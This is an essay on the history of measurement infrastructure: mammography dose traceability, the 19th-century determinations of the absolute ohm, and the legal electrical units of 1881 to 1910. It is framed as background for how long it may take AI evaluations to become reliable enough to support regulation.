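# How long measurement infrastructure took for electricity, ionizing radiation and nanomaterials, and what that suggests for AI evaluation

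## What a measurement infrastructure consists of and how to date it

A measurement infrastructure is the set of definitions, instruments, written procedures and laboratories that lets people in different places measure the same thing and get compatible answers. Electricity, ionizing radiation and manufactured nanomaterials (materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre) each acquired one, or part of one, after people were already using them. Work on electrical units began in 1861, the measurement of X-rays goes back to their discovery in 1895, and work on nanomaterials began in 2006. Governments now want to regulate artificial intelligence based partly on AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The three older histories may show how long it takes for a measurement to become reliable enough to support regulation.

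Metrology is the science of measurement. The *Directors’ Message on World Metrology Day 2026* (2026), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes scientific metrology as the work that makes measurements accurate and comparable across borders, and legal metrology as the work that gets them applied consistently and fairly. People in policy often use the wider term "quality infrastructure", which in the OECD's *Reinforcing Regulatory Frameworks through Standards, Measurements and Assurance* covers metrology, written standards, laboratory accreditation, product assessment and market surveillance.

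### Why a limit needs a method

For example, whether a television set meets the US radiation limit depends on how the inspector measures it. eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives the limit as 0.5 milliroentgens per hour. The roentgen is a unit for the ionization that X-rays produce in air. X-rays spread out as they travel, so a set that fails with the detector five centimetres away may pass at fifty. The detector's size also matters, because a tiny one held over a leak reads the peak, while a wide one averages the peak with the weaker radiation around it.

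The regulation therefore fixes the distance at five centimetres from any point on the set's surface and the detector's cross-section at ten square centimetres, and it requires a correction for detectors of any other size. Without those conditions, a manufacturer and an inspector could both measure correctly and report different numbers, and the inspector could not enforce the limit if the manufacturer challenged it in court.

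Two people can follow the same written method exactly and still get different results if their instruments disagree. If one meter reads ten percent high and another ten percent low, a machine exactly at a limit of 3.0 will measure 3.3 or 2.7, depending on which meter is used. Making instruments agree takes laboratories, and the X-ray dose of a mammogram is an example of how many.

### One dose, followed up the chain

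The 8,800 certified mammography sites in the US take about 40 million mammograms a year, according to *Safe Mammography Doses* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US national measurement laboratory. The legal dose limit is 3.0 milligray per view. The gray is the unit of absorbed dose, equal to one joule of radiation energy deposited in each kilogram of matter.

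A dose limit also has to specify what receives the dose. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Part 900—Mammography* (1997), define a "standard breast" as one compressed to 4.2 centimetres that is half glandular tissue and half fat. The limit applies to the average dose to the glandular tissue in one top-to-bottom view of a test object (a "phantom") that simulates this breast, with the machine at the settings the clinic would use for a patient.

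JCGM (2012), the joint committee of eight international organizations that keeps the official vocabulary of metrology, defines a *quantity* as a property whose size can be expressed as a number and a reference, such as absorbed dose. A *unit* is a conventional amount of a quantity, used to compare other amounts of it. The unit of absorbed dose is the gray. The *measurand* is the particular quantity that someone sets out to determine, specified closely enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. "The dose from a mammogram" is too loose to be a measurand, since breasts vary in thickness and composition. Using a standard breast removes that variation, but it also means that the regulated number is no actual patient's dose.

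James Olthoff, NIST's chief metrologist, writes in the agency's *Keepers of the Right Answer* that any measurement question has a correct answer. That seems right only to the extent that someone has defined the question. As JCGM points out, a definition contains a finite amount of detail, so even the most refined measurement gives a range of values rather than a single one.

The dose to glandular tissue is calculated from a measurement in air, because no instrument sits inside the tissue. The medical physicist who surveys the mammography machine each year places an ionization chamber, a small air-filled detector, in the beam. It measures the *air kerma*, the energy that the X-rays transfer to charged particles in each kilogram of air. The physicist then uses a table to convert this reading into a tissue dose. In one such table, the *Mammography Dose Evaluation Table*, the conversion depends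 on the X-ray tube's voltage, the materials of its target and filter, and the beam's half-value layer, which is the thickness of aluminium that halves the beam's strength.

Under the rule in eCFR, a laboratory must in turn calibrate the physicist's chamber (check its readings against known values) at least every two years, to within 6 percent, and the calibration must be traceable to a national standard. A calibration is traceable if NIST performs it, or if the laboratory performing it takes NIST's proficiency test at least every two years and agrees with the national standard to within 3 percent.

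A *standard*, in this sense, is an object or apparatus that embodies a unit and against which people check instruments. NIST's standard for mammography is a free-air ionization chamber, which needs no other radiation instrument to calibrate it. X-rays pass through a known volume V of air of density ρ, the chamber collects the electric current I that they release, and the physicists calculate:

air-kerma rate = (I / ρV) × (W/e) × corrections

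W/e is the average energy it takes to release a unit of charge in air, about 33.97 joules per coulomb. Most of the work goes into the corrections. Kessler, Burns and O'Brien (2011), in *Key comparison BIPM.RI(I)-K7*, list them for the NIST chamber and its counterpart at BIPM. The largest, which allows for X-rays that the air absorbs on the way, was 5 or 6 percent at NIST and 2 or 3 percent at BIPM.

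NIST cannot find a mistake in its standard by checking the standard against itself, so it takes part in *comparisons*, in which several laboratories measure the same thing to see whether they agree. In the first comparison between NIST and BIPM for mammography X-rays, both laboratories calibrated the same ordinary ionization chamber. NIST calibrated it at least thirty times in each of four beams before sending it to BIPM and at least ten times after it came back. BIPM calibrated it three times in January 2010. NIST's values were 0.3 to 0.4 percent below BIPM's, about the difference one would expect from the combined uncertainty of 0.32 percent.

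The exercise also shows the difference between precision and accuracy, which people often treat as the same thing. *Precision* is how closely repeated results agree, and NIST's repeated calibrations scattered by about 0.17 percent. *Accuracy* is how close results are to the true value. More repetition would have given NIST a steadier average, but that average would still have been below BIPM's, and the comparison alone cannot establish which laboratory was closer to the true value.

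Kessler and colleagues also had a problem with the measurand, because two specialist laboratories had produced slightly different beams from what looked like the same specification. Both laboratories used the same tube voltages and nearly the same molybdenum filters, 32 micrometres thick at NIST and 30 at BIPM. Yet their beams' half-value layers differed by 22 to 30 micrometres of aluminium, and the difference in filters accounted for only about 9 of those. The team had to fit a line through NIST's results to make the two sets comparable.

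JCGM's formal term for this arrangement is *metrological traceability*. A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. In mammography, the tolerance is 6 percent at the clinic and 3 percent at the calibration laboratory, and the two standards at the top of the chain differ by less than half a percent. JCGM warns that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody made a mistake. This matters for law. A chamber that reads 6 percent low is within the clinic's tolerance, but a machine that delivers 3.1 milligray would measure 2.9 with that chamber and pass.

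To check their methods for measuring a substance, laboratories use a *reference material*, a well-characterised sample with known values. These matter less for X-rays than in other fields. NIST makes one from peanut butter for checking the values on nutrition labels. A *documentary standard* is a written rule, such as the set of X-ray beams that the International Electrotechnical Commission recommends for testing diagnostic equipment. Laboratories also write detailed rules for their own staff. NIST's *Calibration of X-Ray Radiation Detectors* (2026) is 84 pages long and restricts calibration to chambers already known to be stable.

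### When a measurement binds someone

None of this constrains anyone until an authority acts on a result. A *binding regulatory judgment* is a decision with legal force, such as a ban, a fine or a refusal of approval, that must hold up if challenged in court. In mammography, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can suspend or revoke the certificate a facility needs to operate if the facility fails to meet the quality standards. The FDA must normally give notice and the chance of a hearing first. If the failure poses a serious risk to health, it can suspend the certificate first but must then offer a hearing within 60 days.

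The dose limit also constrains facilities well before that stage. A facility whose machine fails the dose test must correct the fault before it examines anyone else with the failed component, whereas many other failed tests allow 30 days for the correction. A clinic that could lose its certificate over a reading of 3.2 has good reason to dispute the reading, and the agency will defend it by citing the chain of calibrations behind it.

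The same field also uses recommendations, duties to report and voluntary standards, which are weaker than binding judgments but easy to confuse with them. The physicist's yearly report recommends improvements, but a *recommendation* is only advice and cannot by itself close a clinic. A facility also has a *duty to report* serious complaints to its accrediting body if it cannot resolve them. The authorities can punish a facility for staying silent, but the report does not decide whether its doses are acceptable. A *voluntary standard* is a documentary standard that a company can choose whether to adopt, until a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Rougher measurements are usually good enough for all three, because nobody loses a legal right based on the number alone.

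### Six milestones

A thing rarely becomes measurable on a single date, so it helps to compare histories by looking for the same six events in each.

1. **Practical need.** People lose money, health or a dispute because measurements are missing or do not agree.
2. **Provisional measure.** Practitioners adopt something workable, such as a chosen object that serves as the unit, or a visible effect that stands in for a quantity they cannot yet measure.
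3. **Agreed definition.** A body with standing in the field fixes the quantity and its unit in words.
4. **Agreement between laboratories.** A comparison shows that independent laboratories get compatible results.
5. **Entry into law.** A statute or regulation adopts the unit, or sets a limit in terms of it.
6. **A legal decision that rests on the measure.** An authority bans, fines or refuses on the strength of a result, and the decision stands.

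This order is natural, but nothing enforces it. Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992 and required every facility to have a certificate by October 1, 1994. At that point NIST had no suitable standard. According to *National Air-Kerma Standards for Mammography*, a planning document from the US Council on Ionizing Radiation Measurements and Standards (CIRMS), NIST produced its reference beams with tungsten tubes, while mammography machines mostly used molybdenum, which gives a quite different mix of X-ray energies. Only the German national laboratory, the PTB, had the right standard, so the FDA chose to send its own reference chamber to Germany. CIRMS estimated that catching up would take at least two person-years and $250,000 at NIST in each of two years, plus further sums for the FDA and the calibration laboratories. NIST did catch up, and its *Measurements and Calibrations*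 describes a standard, developed with the FDA, that covers 17 kinds of molybdenum and rhodium beam.

A *lead time* is the number of years between two stated milestones, and here it depends almost entirely on which milestones are chosen. The first standards that facilities had to meet came two years after the statute. Those were interim rules, and the final ones replaced them in April 1999, seven years after the statute. The comparison between NIST and BIPM came eighteen years after the statute. The lead time from that comparison to binding standards is therefore negative, since facilities had already been working under such standards for fifteen years. Counting from the discovery of X-rays gives about a century, which is also a reasonable answer because the drafters of 1992 inherited the gray, the free-air chamber and a working German standard, and the shorter figures leave out the time it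 took to develop them. Six milestones make fifteen possible pairs, so a writer who wants a long or a short lead time can usually find one.

The milestones are also less sharply defined than a list suggests. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its two working groups tried and failed to agree on a new definition of "measurement uncertainty" for the next edition of the vocabulary. In a webinar poll, two-thirds of some 450 respondents favoured the new wording and half wanted more justification for it. The draft kept the old definition. Every calibration in the mammography chain depends on that term, and the clinics kept operating, so an unresolved dispute over a definition is not in itself a reason to delay a law.

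*The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, observes that the physical measurement infrastructure has been in place for over a century but that its digital counterpart does not yet exist. The question is whether AI evaluation needs decades of similar work before regulators can base a ban, a fine or a refusal of approval on a test result and have the decision upheld in court. If it does not, regulators need to know which of the six milestones they can skip, borrow or take out of order.

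## The absolute ohm and why careful measurements of it disagreed, 1852 to 1892

In the 1850s telegraph engineers began to measure electrical resistance, which determines how much current a given voltage drives through a wire. They used it to locate faults in cables. An engineer who knew the resistance of one mile of cable could measure the resistance from the shore to a break and divide to find the distance. If the measuring coil was wrong by 5 percent, the repair ship would arrive 20 miles from a break that was 400 miles away. Companies began to test cables more carefully after a string of failures in 1853 and 1854, according to the IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*. Even so, the first Atlantic cable, in 1858, worked for only a month.

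Telegraph engineers had no common unit of resistance. The British calibrated their coils in miles of copper wire, the French in kilometres of iron wire and the Germans in miles of iron wire. Each telegraph company picked its own length and thickness of wire (Jayson, 2015, *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*). Physicists had their own units too. In 1843 Charles Wheatstone proposed a foot of copper wire weighing 100 grains, and in 1848 M. H. Jacobi sent colleagues copies of a longer wire. By 1864 a table of the resistance units in use had about fourteen entries.

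### A speed or a column of mercury

The British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on electrical standards in 1861, after two cable engineers, Latimer Clark and Charles Bright, read a paper at its annual meeting asking for a single system of units. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, pressed for the committee, and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin was its secretary. James Clerk Maxwell joined in 1862 and is not among the six authors the IEEE Milestones Wiki lists for that year's report, so some later accounts are wrong to call him the committee's first chairman.

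The committee had two serious candidates for a unit. In 1860 Werner Siemens, the German telegraph manufacturer, had proposed the resistance of a column of pure mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. Any laboratory could in principle make its own standard by filling a tube, and a liquid has none of the strains that drawing and winding leave in a wire.

The other candidate was an *absolute unit*, defined through length, mass and time instead of a chosen object or material. The German physicist Wilhelm Weber had published a system of such units in 1851. In Weber's system, resistance has the units of speed. A current is proportional to the magnetic field it produces multiplied by a length. The voltage across a wire moving through a magnetic field is the field multiplied by a length and by the wire's speed. Resistance is voltage divided by current, so the field and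 the length cancel, leaving a speed.

Absolute units simplify energy calculations. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, which in absolute units is already in mechanical units of power. With a mercury unit, someone first has to measure a conversion factor. The disadvantage of absolute units is that measuring a wire's absolute resistance takes a delicate experiment, while comparing the resistances of two wires is easy.

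Weber's results also gave some reason for caution. In his 1878 paper *Research on the Absolute Unit of Electrical Resistance*, the American physicist Henry Rowland quotes three measurements that Weber made of one circuit in 1851. The values were 1898, 1900 and 1903 × 10⁸ millimetres per second, which agree to about a quarter of a percent. Yet Weber's absolute scale differed by about 8 percent from the one the committee later arrived at.

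The committee chose the absolute definition anyway and set the unit at 10 million metres per second. This size suited telegraph work because a mile of ordinary telegraph wire came to about ten units, and the unit was only a few percent larger than Siemens's. The committee then made wire coils as close to that resistance as it could, and Jenkin sold copies from February 1865 for £2 10s.

The unit was therefore defined as a speed, 10 million metres per second, and the coil was only a standard built to match it, which later experiments might show to be wrong. Electricians came to call the coils' actual resistance the "BA unit" and kept "ohm" for the value the committee had aimed for.

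### The rotating coil

Thomson devised the experiment that set the value of the coils. Maxwell, Jenkin and the physicist Balfour Stewart carried it out at King's College in 1863, and Maxwell and Jenkin repeated it in 1864 with Charles Hockin. They hung a small magnet on a silk fibre at the centre of an upright circular coil, joined the coil's ends to form a closed circuit, and spun the coil about its vertical diameter. The Earth's magnetic field induced a current in the moving coil, and the magnetic field of that current turned the magnet away from magnetic north. A higher coil resistance gave a smaller current and therefore a smaller deflection.

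Suppose that the coil has n turns of radius a and makes N revolutions per second, and that the horizontal part of the Earth's field is H. Start the clock when the plane of the coil points to magnetic north. The magnetic flux through all the turns together is then

nπa²H sin(2πNt)

The voltage is the rate at which this changes, and dividing the voltage by R gives the current:

i = (2π²nNa²H / R) cos(2πNt)

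A current i in the coil produces a field of 2πni/a at its centre, at right angles to the plane of the coil. The north–south part of this field averages to zero over a revolution. The east–west part varies as cos²(2πNt), which averages one half, so the mean east–west field is

½ × (2πn/a) × (2π²nNa²H / R) = 2π³n²NaH / R

The magnet settles at an angle θ from north, where tan θ is the east–west field divided by H. The Earth's field therefore cancels, and

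R = 2π³n²Na cot θ

The experimenters need only the coil's number of turns, its radius, its speed of rotation and the angle through which the magnet turns. The strength of the Earth's field cancels out, because the same field drives the current and pulls the magnet back towards north.

An actual run of the experiment shows how much correction the formula needs. In 1880 the physicist Lord Rayleigh, the new head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, repeated it with Arthur Schuster, using the committee's old apparatus. Rayleigh's *Scientific Papers* (1900) reprints their account. The committee had timed its coil with a bell that rang every hundred revolutions, and needed ten or twenty minutes to get a good figure. Rayleigh instead watched a toothed card on the axle through slits attached to a vibrating tuning fork, which gave him 127.4 glimpses a second. When a ring of 32 teeth appeared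 to stand still, the coil was making 127.4/32, or 3.98, revolutions per second. Rayleigh held it at that speed by letting the driving cord run through his fingers.

On the evening of December 6 four spins at this speed gave an average deflection of tan θ = 0.0788, or about 4.5 degrees. The coil had 313 turns and a mean radius of about 0.158 metres, so

R = 2π³ × 313² × 3.98 × 0.158 / 0.0788 ≈ 48.5 million metres per second

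Two corrections bring this down. The windings were in two halves with a gap between them for the fibre, so they acted on the magnet a little more weakly than the formula assumes. Correcting for this reduces R to about 47.4 million. The larger correction is for *self-induction*. A changing current induces a voltage in its own coil that opposes the change, which makes the current weaker than the formula assumes and delays its peak. Correcting for this reduces R to about 45.6 million. The hanging magnet also induces a small current in the coil, and correcting for that adds back 0.2 percent. The result is about 45.7 million metres per second, or 4.57 ohms.

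The simple formula treats the weakening from self-induction as extra resistance. An experimenter who underestimates self-induction therefore overestimates R, and the error grows with speed. At the committee's highest speeds the correction was about 8 percent.

### Two percent either way

Rayleigh and Schuster estimated from the scatter in the committee's experiments that its result had an even chance of being within 0.1 percent of the right value, a range known as the "probable error". Within ten years, two other physicists had published results that differed from the committee's by about twenty times that amount. Friedrich Kohlrausch, in Germany, found that the BA unit was nearly 2 percent larger than the ohm, while Ludvig Lorenz, in Denmark, found that it was about 2 percent smaller.

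Cable companies could ignore the disagreement over the ohm's absolute value, because a stable, widely copied coil was good enough for their work. Finding a fault means dividing one resistance by another, so an error in the unit cancels as long as both figures come from copies of the same coil. The historian Bruce Hunt (2020) writes in *Units and Standards* that standard ohms soon became a key part of quality control in the cable industry, which aimed to make a cable that was in effect a chain of them.

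The error mattered in experiments on energy, and there was already a sign of it in James Joule's work on heat. Joule had measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat, first by friction and later by passing a current through a wire. The second method uses I²R to calculate the work, so it depends on the absolute value of R. If the true resistance is lower than the value marked on the coil, the experimenter overestimates the work the current did, and electrical heating seems to take more work than friction for the same heat. Joule's electrical figure was higher than his friction figure, and Rowland pointed out that a correction of 0.88 percent to the BA unit nearly removed the difference. The mismatch alone could not show whether the resistance or the measurement of heat was wrong.

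In his own experiment, Rowland reversed the current in one coil and measured the brief current this induced in another. He wound both coils himself and determined each important factor in at least two ways. He found the BA unit to be 0.9911 ohms.

Rowland also tried to explain why the others disagreed. Kohlrausch's method depended on the area of a large coil that the experimenter flipped over in the Earth's magnetic field. The formula used the square of the area, and therefore the fourth power of the radius. The wire was about three millimetres thick and lay in layers from 115 to 142 millimetres from the centre, which made it unclear where to measure the radius. Changing the radius by half a millimetre could lower Kohlrausch's result by 1.4 percent, leaving it only 0.6 percent above the committee's. Weber had wound the coil years earlier and used it in a determination of 1862. Rowland noted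 that the measurements with this coil were the only ones that put the BA unit above the ohm. One badly measured coil could explain why both German results fell on the same side of the committee's, so they were weaker evidence than two independent results would have been.

The committee's readings also differed depending on which way the coil spun, by about 3 percent on average and in one case by 8 percent. Jenkin blamed a twist in the silk fibre. Rowland calculated that a twist large enough to explain a typical difference would have held the magnet about 12 degrees away from north before the coil moved, an offset that would surely have been noticed. He suspected stray currents in the metal frame, which would grow with speed. He extrapolated the committee's results from fast and slow spins to zero speed and got 0.9926 ohms for the BA unit.

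### The faulty correction

Rayleigh and Schuster found the main cause, although a misprint in the committee's report delayed them. Their deflections at high speed were well below what the report had led them to expect. They checked every explanation they could think of, and even unwound the coil to look for a bad contact. "After much vexation and delay", Rayleigh wrote, they discovered that the report understated the effect of self-induction by a factor of nearly ten.

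That slip was only in the printed statement, but it led them to check the figure the committee had used in its calculations, which was also wrong. The committee had taken the coil's self-induction, which is a length in these units, to be 437,440 metres. Rayleigh and W. D. Niven recalculated it from the coil's dimensions and got about 451,000. A separate electrical measurement gave 450,000 to 455,000, and the value that best fitted the new deflections was also about 451,000. Maxwell had already worked out that about 457,000 best fitted the committee's own deflections, but he had trusted the earlier calculation from the coil's dimensions instead.

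The committee's lower figure would have raised R by about 0.3 percent in the December spin and by about twice that at the committee's top speeds. The committee therefore overestimated the resistance of its test coils, and the standards it issued had too little resistance.

Rayleigh and Schuster also tested Rowland's explanation by inserting insulating pieces into the frame. Bridging the insulation, which let currents flow in the frame, reduced a deflection of 516 scale divisions by only 0.86. Rowland's extrapolation had worked mostly because an error in self-induction also grows with the square of the speed. Rayleigh suspected another mistake, that someone had swapped the width and depth of the windings when calculating the coil's magnetic effect. Correcting that would take the committee's result from 0.9926 to 0.9910, almost exactly Rowland's value, but he suggested this "with all reserve"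 because he could no longer trace the original calculation.

The committee calculated its probable error from the scatter of repeated readings, so that figure could not have reflected any of these mistakes. A wrong value for self-induction shifts all the readings at a given speed in the same direction. Physicists of the time called this a "constant error", and taking more readings does not reduce it. Weber's three results, like NIST's repeated calibrations for mammography, were evidence of precision, not accuracy.

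Rayleigh and Schuster's result was 0.9893 ohms. Setting constant errors aside, they put the chance that it was wrong by as much as 0.1 percent at one in ten. In 1882 Rayleigh's team finished a second set of measurements with a new coil 1.5 times as large and got 0.9865 ohms, almost 0.3 percent lower. Rayleigh had ordered the larger coil because he rightly suspected that the main risk of error was in measuring the old one, whose thick wire had gone back on unevenly after they unwound it.

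### How the results came together

| Experimenters | Year | Method | BA unit in ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Association committee | 1864 | Rotating coil | 1 (intended) |
| Kohlrausch | 1870 | Flipped coil and swinging magnet | about 1.02 |
| Lorenz | 1873 | Rotating disc | about 0.98 |
| Rowland | 1878 | Induced current | 0.9911 |
| Rayleigh and Schuster | 1881 | Rotating coil | 0.9893 |
| Rayleigh and colleagues | 1882 | Larger rotating coil | 0.9865 |
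| Rayleigh and Sidgwick | 1883 | Rotating disc | 0.9868 |
| Mascart | 1884 | Induced current | 0.9861 |
| Kohlrausch | 1887 | Swinging magnet | 0.9866 |
| Wuilleumier | 1890 | Rotating coil balanced against a steady current | 0.9869 |
| Duncan and Wilkes | 1890 | Rotating disc | 0.9863 |

In 1890 the Board of Trade, the British ministry for commerce, appointed a committee on electrical standards. The values available to it included those from 1882 onwards, which span less than 0.1 percent, whereas the results of the early 1870s had spanned 4 percent. The original coils were about 1.3 percent too small, or thirteen times the committee's probable error.

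Physicists trusted the later agreement because it came from different methods. In the rotating-disc method, which Lorenz invented, a metal disc spins in the field of a coil that carries a battery current, and the experimenter balances the voltage between the disc's centre and edge against the voltage across the resistance. The method requires no swinging magnet and no correction for the self-induction of a spinning coil, so it was unlikely to share the committee's mistake. Rayleigh compared six methods in 1882 and judged this one the most promising, because errors in the main quantities affected its result least. *From the Determination of the Ohm to the Discovery of Argon* (Christopoulou and Arabatzis, 2024) recounts that by 1885 a French textbook could list more than twenty individuals or teams and at least seven physical methods. It quotes the German physicist Gustav Wiedemann, who argued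 in 1882 that the final value must not rest on a single method or place, and that experimenters should also keep altering the apparatus.

### Technique or loyalty

Historians disagree about how much of the delay was due to technique. Christopoulou and Arabatzis focus on how the experimenters controlled errors, but they accept that national rivalries and personal agendas made consensus harder to reach. They cite Simon Schaffer, who wrote that agreement came by "fiat", meaning that people in authority settled the matter before the measurements could. They also cite Graeme Gooday, who likewise doubts that accuracy was decisive. Kathryn Olesko compared German and British habits of precision and found that the two communities differed over how much error was tolerable. Hunt puts more weight on the telegraph industry, whose demand for a standard first brought physicists and engineers together.

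Self-induction and badly measured coils account for most of the disagreement between laboratories. Commercial loyalty explains the measured values poorly. The most damaging criticism of the committee's calculations came from Cambridge, where Rayleigh had succeeded Maxwell, and it showed that the British coils were wrong. Kohlrausch, whose first result had been the furthest above the committee's, lowered his value by more than 3 percent in 1887, to one that neither side had started with. Loyalty did give people reasons to prefer one unit to another, since Siemens had a unit to defend and the British cable firms had bought coils. Mercury was also less reproducible in practice than its supporters hoped, since Rowland reported that old Siemens units differed among themselves by one or two percent.

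Rivalry better explains why so many units survived. Jayson notes that in 1881, twenty years after the committee began work, various countries were still using 15 different units of resistance.

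## Legal electrical units, from Paris in 1881 to the reform of 1948

By 1881 physicists agreed on how to define the ohm, but not yet on which coil of wire had that resistance. A company that sells electricity, or a factory that orders a dynamo to a specification, cannot wait for such a dispute to end. It needs a *legal unit*, a value that people agree to use in contracts and meters even if they know it is slightly off.

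Only an experiment can show which object has a resistance of one absolute ohm. The law defines a legal ohm as the resistance of a specified object, such as a column of mercury of a certain length. That resistance is exactly one legal ohm by definition, and the uncertainty is in how far the legal ohm differs from the absolute one. A better experiment improves the estimate of that difference without changing what anyone owes under a contract.

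### A "legal ohm" without a law

In 1881 the French government called an international congress of electricians in Paris to adopt definitions that legislatures could use. The US Bureau of Standards (now NIST) reprinted the resolutions in a circular of 1916. The congress kept the British Association's absolute definitions of the ohm and the volt, and defined the ampere as the current that one volt produces in one ohm. It chose to represent the ohm physically with a column of mercury, which Siemens had used for his rival unit in the 1860s. The column would be one square millimetre in cross-section, at 0 °C, and an international commission would determine its length by new experiments.

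The commission met in 1882 and put off its decision. In 1884 an international conference chose a column of 106 centimetres and named the result the "legal ohm". Most of the best measurements were already very close to 106.3, but the delegates wanted a provisional figure in which every digit was certain. 106 was also close to the average of all the results, which differed by more than 2 percent. The legal ohm was therefore about 0.3 percent smaller than one based on 106.3 centimetres.

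No government ever enacted the unit. Thomas Mendenhall, head of the US office of weights and measures, wrote in *Legal Units of Electric Measure* (1895) that he did not know of even a city that had. He reported that "practical men" had nevertheless adopted it quickly and wound great numbers of resistance coils to match it.

Mixing units could cause larger errors than the missing three millimetres. Expressed as a column of mercury, the Siemens unit was 100 centimetres long, the BA unit 104.8 and the legal ohm 106. Suppose an engineer measured the resistance of a mile of cable with a BA coil and later used a legal-ohm coil to measure the resistance from the shore to a break 400 miles out. The engineer would place the break at 400 × 104.8/106, or about 395.5 miles.

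### Chicago and the first statutes

In the 1880s companies began to sell electricity for light and power, and engineers now needed to measure more than resistance. According to Silsbee's *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (1949), no national laboratories yet existed to check their instruments. Engineers needed standards that an isolated laboratory could make from written instructions.

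Mercury suited the ohm because it is easy to purify. For the ampere, physicists used the silver voltameter, in which a current flows through a solution of silver nitrate and deposits silver on a platinum bowl. The experimenter weighs the bowl before and after. One ampere deposits about 0.001118 grams a second, or about four grams an hour. For the volt, they used the Clark cell, a battery with electrodes of mercury and zinc amalgam. They took its voltage to be 1.434 volts at 15 °C.

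In December 1890 the Board of Trade appointed a committee, which put these figures into a form suitable for law. Its members came from the Board, the Post Office, the Royal Society, the British Association and the Institution of Electrical Engineers. They discussed their draft with German, French and American representatives at Edinburgh in 1892, and the meeting settled on a mercury column 106.3 centimetres long. It specified the mercury's mass, 14.4521 grams, instead of the column's cross-section. Weighing mercury is easier than measuring the bore of a narrow tube.

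The final decision came only in 1893, at the International Electrical Congress at the Chicago World's Fair. Ten governments sent about thirty delegates, who met separately from the main congress. They included Rowland and the French physicist Mascart, who had both measured the ohm. After six days the delegates recommended eight units for legal adoption, among them the ohm, the ampere, the volt and the watt. They left the unfinished instructions for making a Clark cell to a subcommittee of three, but one member, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, fell ill and died the next year, and the subcommittee never reported.

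The US Congress legislated anyway, and its Act of July 12, 1894 was, by Mendenhall's account, the first general law to establish units of measure for the whole country. It required the National Academy of Sciences to write the missing instructions. The Academy published them in February 1895, so for seven months the US had a legal volt without official instructions for making the cell that represented it.

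Britain followed with an Order in Council on August 23, 1894, three weeks after its committee reported. The Order covered only the ohm, the ampere and the volt, because the committee found most of the other units hard to represent with a physical object. It described each unit first in absolute terms and then in terms of mercury, silver or the Clark cell. A schedule named three pieces of apparatus at the Board of Trade as the actual standards, and the ohm was the resistance of one of them, a coil, at 15.4 °C.

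Mendenhall thought this was bad metrology because the Order made no provision for the coil changing. British officials told him privately that the apparatus was provisional and that they would keep correcting it against the definitions. They did roughly that. When they checked the coil again in 1909, it matched the ohm at 16.4 °C instead of 15.4 °C, and a new Order in January 1910 changed the temperature.

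Canada legislated in July 1894, France issued a decree in April 1896, Germany passed a law in June 1898 and Austria issued an ordinance in July 1900. The other four governments at the Chicago congress did not legislate on its resolutions. The Bureau of Standards found that, strictly speaking, no two of the six countries that legislated had defined the units in the same way.

### Three definitions where two were enough

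Ohm's law, V = IR, determines any one of the three units from the other two, but the Chicago delegates gave each its own physical standard. The standards could therefore be inconsistent, and experiments showed that the voltage produced by one ampere flowing through one ohm differed slightly from one volt.

By 1898 new measurements had shown that the Clark cell gave about 1.4328 volts, if one takes the volt that follows from the ohm and the ampere. The Chicago figure was 1.434. Anyone who measured a voltage by comparing it with a Clark cell, and assigned the cell its Chicago value, got a number that was too high by a factor of

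1.434 / 1.4328 ≈ 1.0008

In these units Ohm's law becomes V = 1.0008 × IR, and the error carries over into calculations of power. When one ampere flows through one ohm, I²R gives 1 watt, VI gives 1.0008 watts and V²/R gives 1.0017 watts. Two American engineers could each rely on standards named in the Act and disagree by 0.17 percent about the power used in the same wire.

The German law avoided the contradiction by using mercury for the ohm and silver for the ampere, deriving the volt from them and leaving out the standard cell. German laboratories still used cells in practice, but they assigned the Clark cell 1.4328 volts, while American, British and French laboratories used 1.434. *The International electrical units 1893–1910* (Rosa, 1910) pointed out that there were now two different values for the volt.

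The silver voltameter had a defect too. Under the Chicago instructions, experimenters were to wrap the silver anode in filter paper so that loose particles would not fall into the bowl and add to its weight. By the time experiments at the Bureau of Standards showed that the paper chemically changed the solution and made the deposit too heavy, most countries' official instructions required it. Silsbee puts the excess at about 150 parts per million, a fifth or less of the error in the Clark cell.

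Few people used the voltameter for routine work, partly because different observers got different amounts of silver. Instead, people usually used a standard cell to measure the voltage across a known resistance, then divided by the resistance to find the current. This was convenient, but any percentage error in the voltage carried over to the current, so the percentage error in power was twice as large.

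### What the laws were for

The British standards were for "use in trade", and the German law is the clearest example of what that could involve. From January 1902, anyone who supplied electricity commercially had to measure it with instruments based on the legal units. The Bundesrath, the council of the German states, could set the permitted error after hearing from the national laboratory. A supplier who broke the rules faced a fine of up to 100 marks or up to four weeks in prison, and the authorities could seize the meter. These penalties depended on measurements in units that scientists were still correcting.

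Trade did not need units much more accurate than the ones it had. The British Order of 1894 gave the accuracy attainable with its standards as 0.01 percent for the ohm and 0.1 percent for the ampere and the volt. The Clark cell's error of about 0.08 percent was just within the 0.1 percent given for the volt.

When the US finally removed the error, the Bureau of Standards' *Announcement of a Change in the Value of the International Volt* (1910) calculated the effect on a 16-candlepower lamp. Its power use, 48.80 watts in the old units, would be 48.72 in the new ones. If the owner kept the supply at 110 volts, as newly defined, the lamp would give 16.08 candles instead of 16. For a customer who bought 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the 0.16 percent change in the watt comes to 1.6 kilowatt-hours.

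The Bureau did know of one sale that had gone wrong. An American customer ordered precision wattmeters from a German manufacturer, who guaranteed their accuracy but forgot that the two countries' volts differed. The volts differed by about 0.05 percent, and the watts therefore differed by about 0.1 percent. The customer rejected one instrument because its error slightly exceeded the contract's limit, though it would have passed if the volts had been the same.

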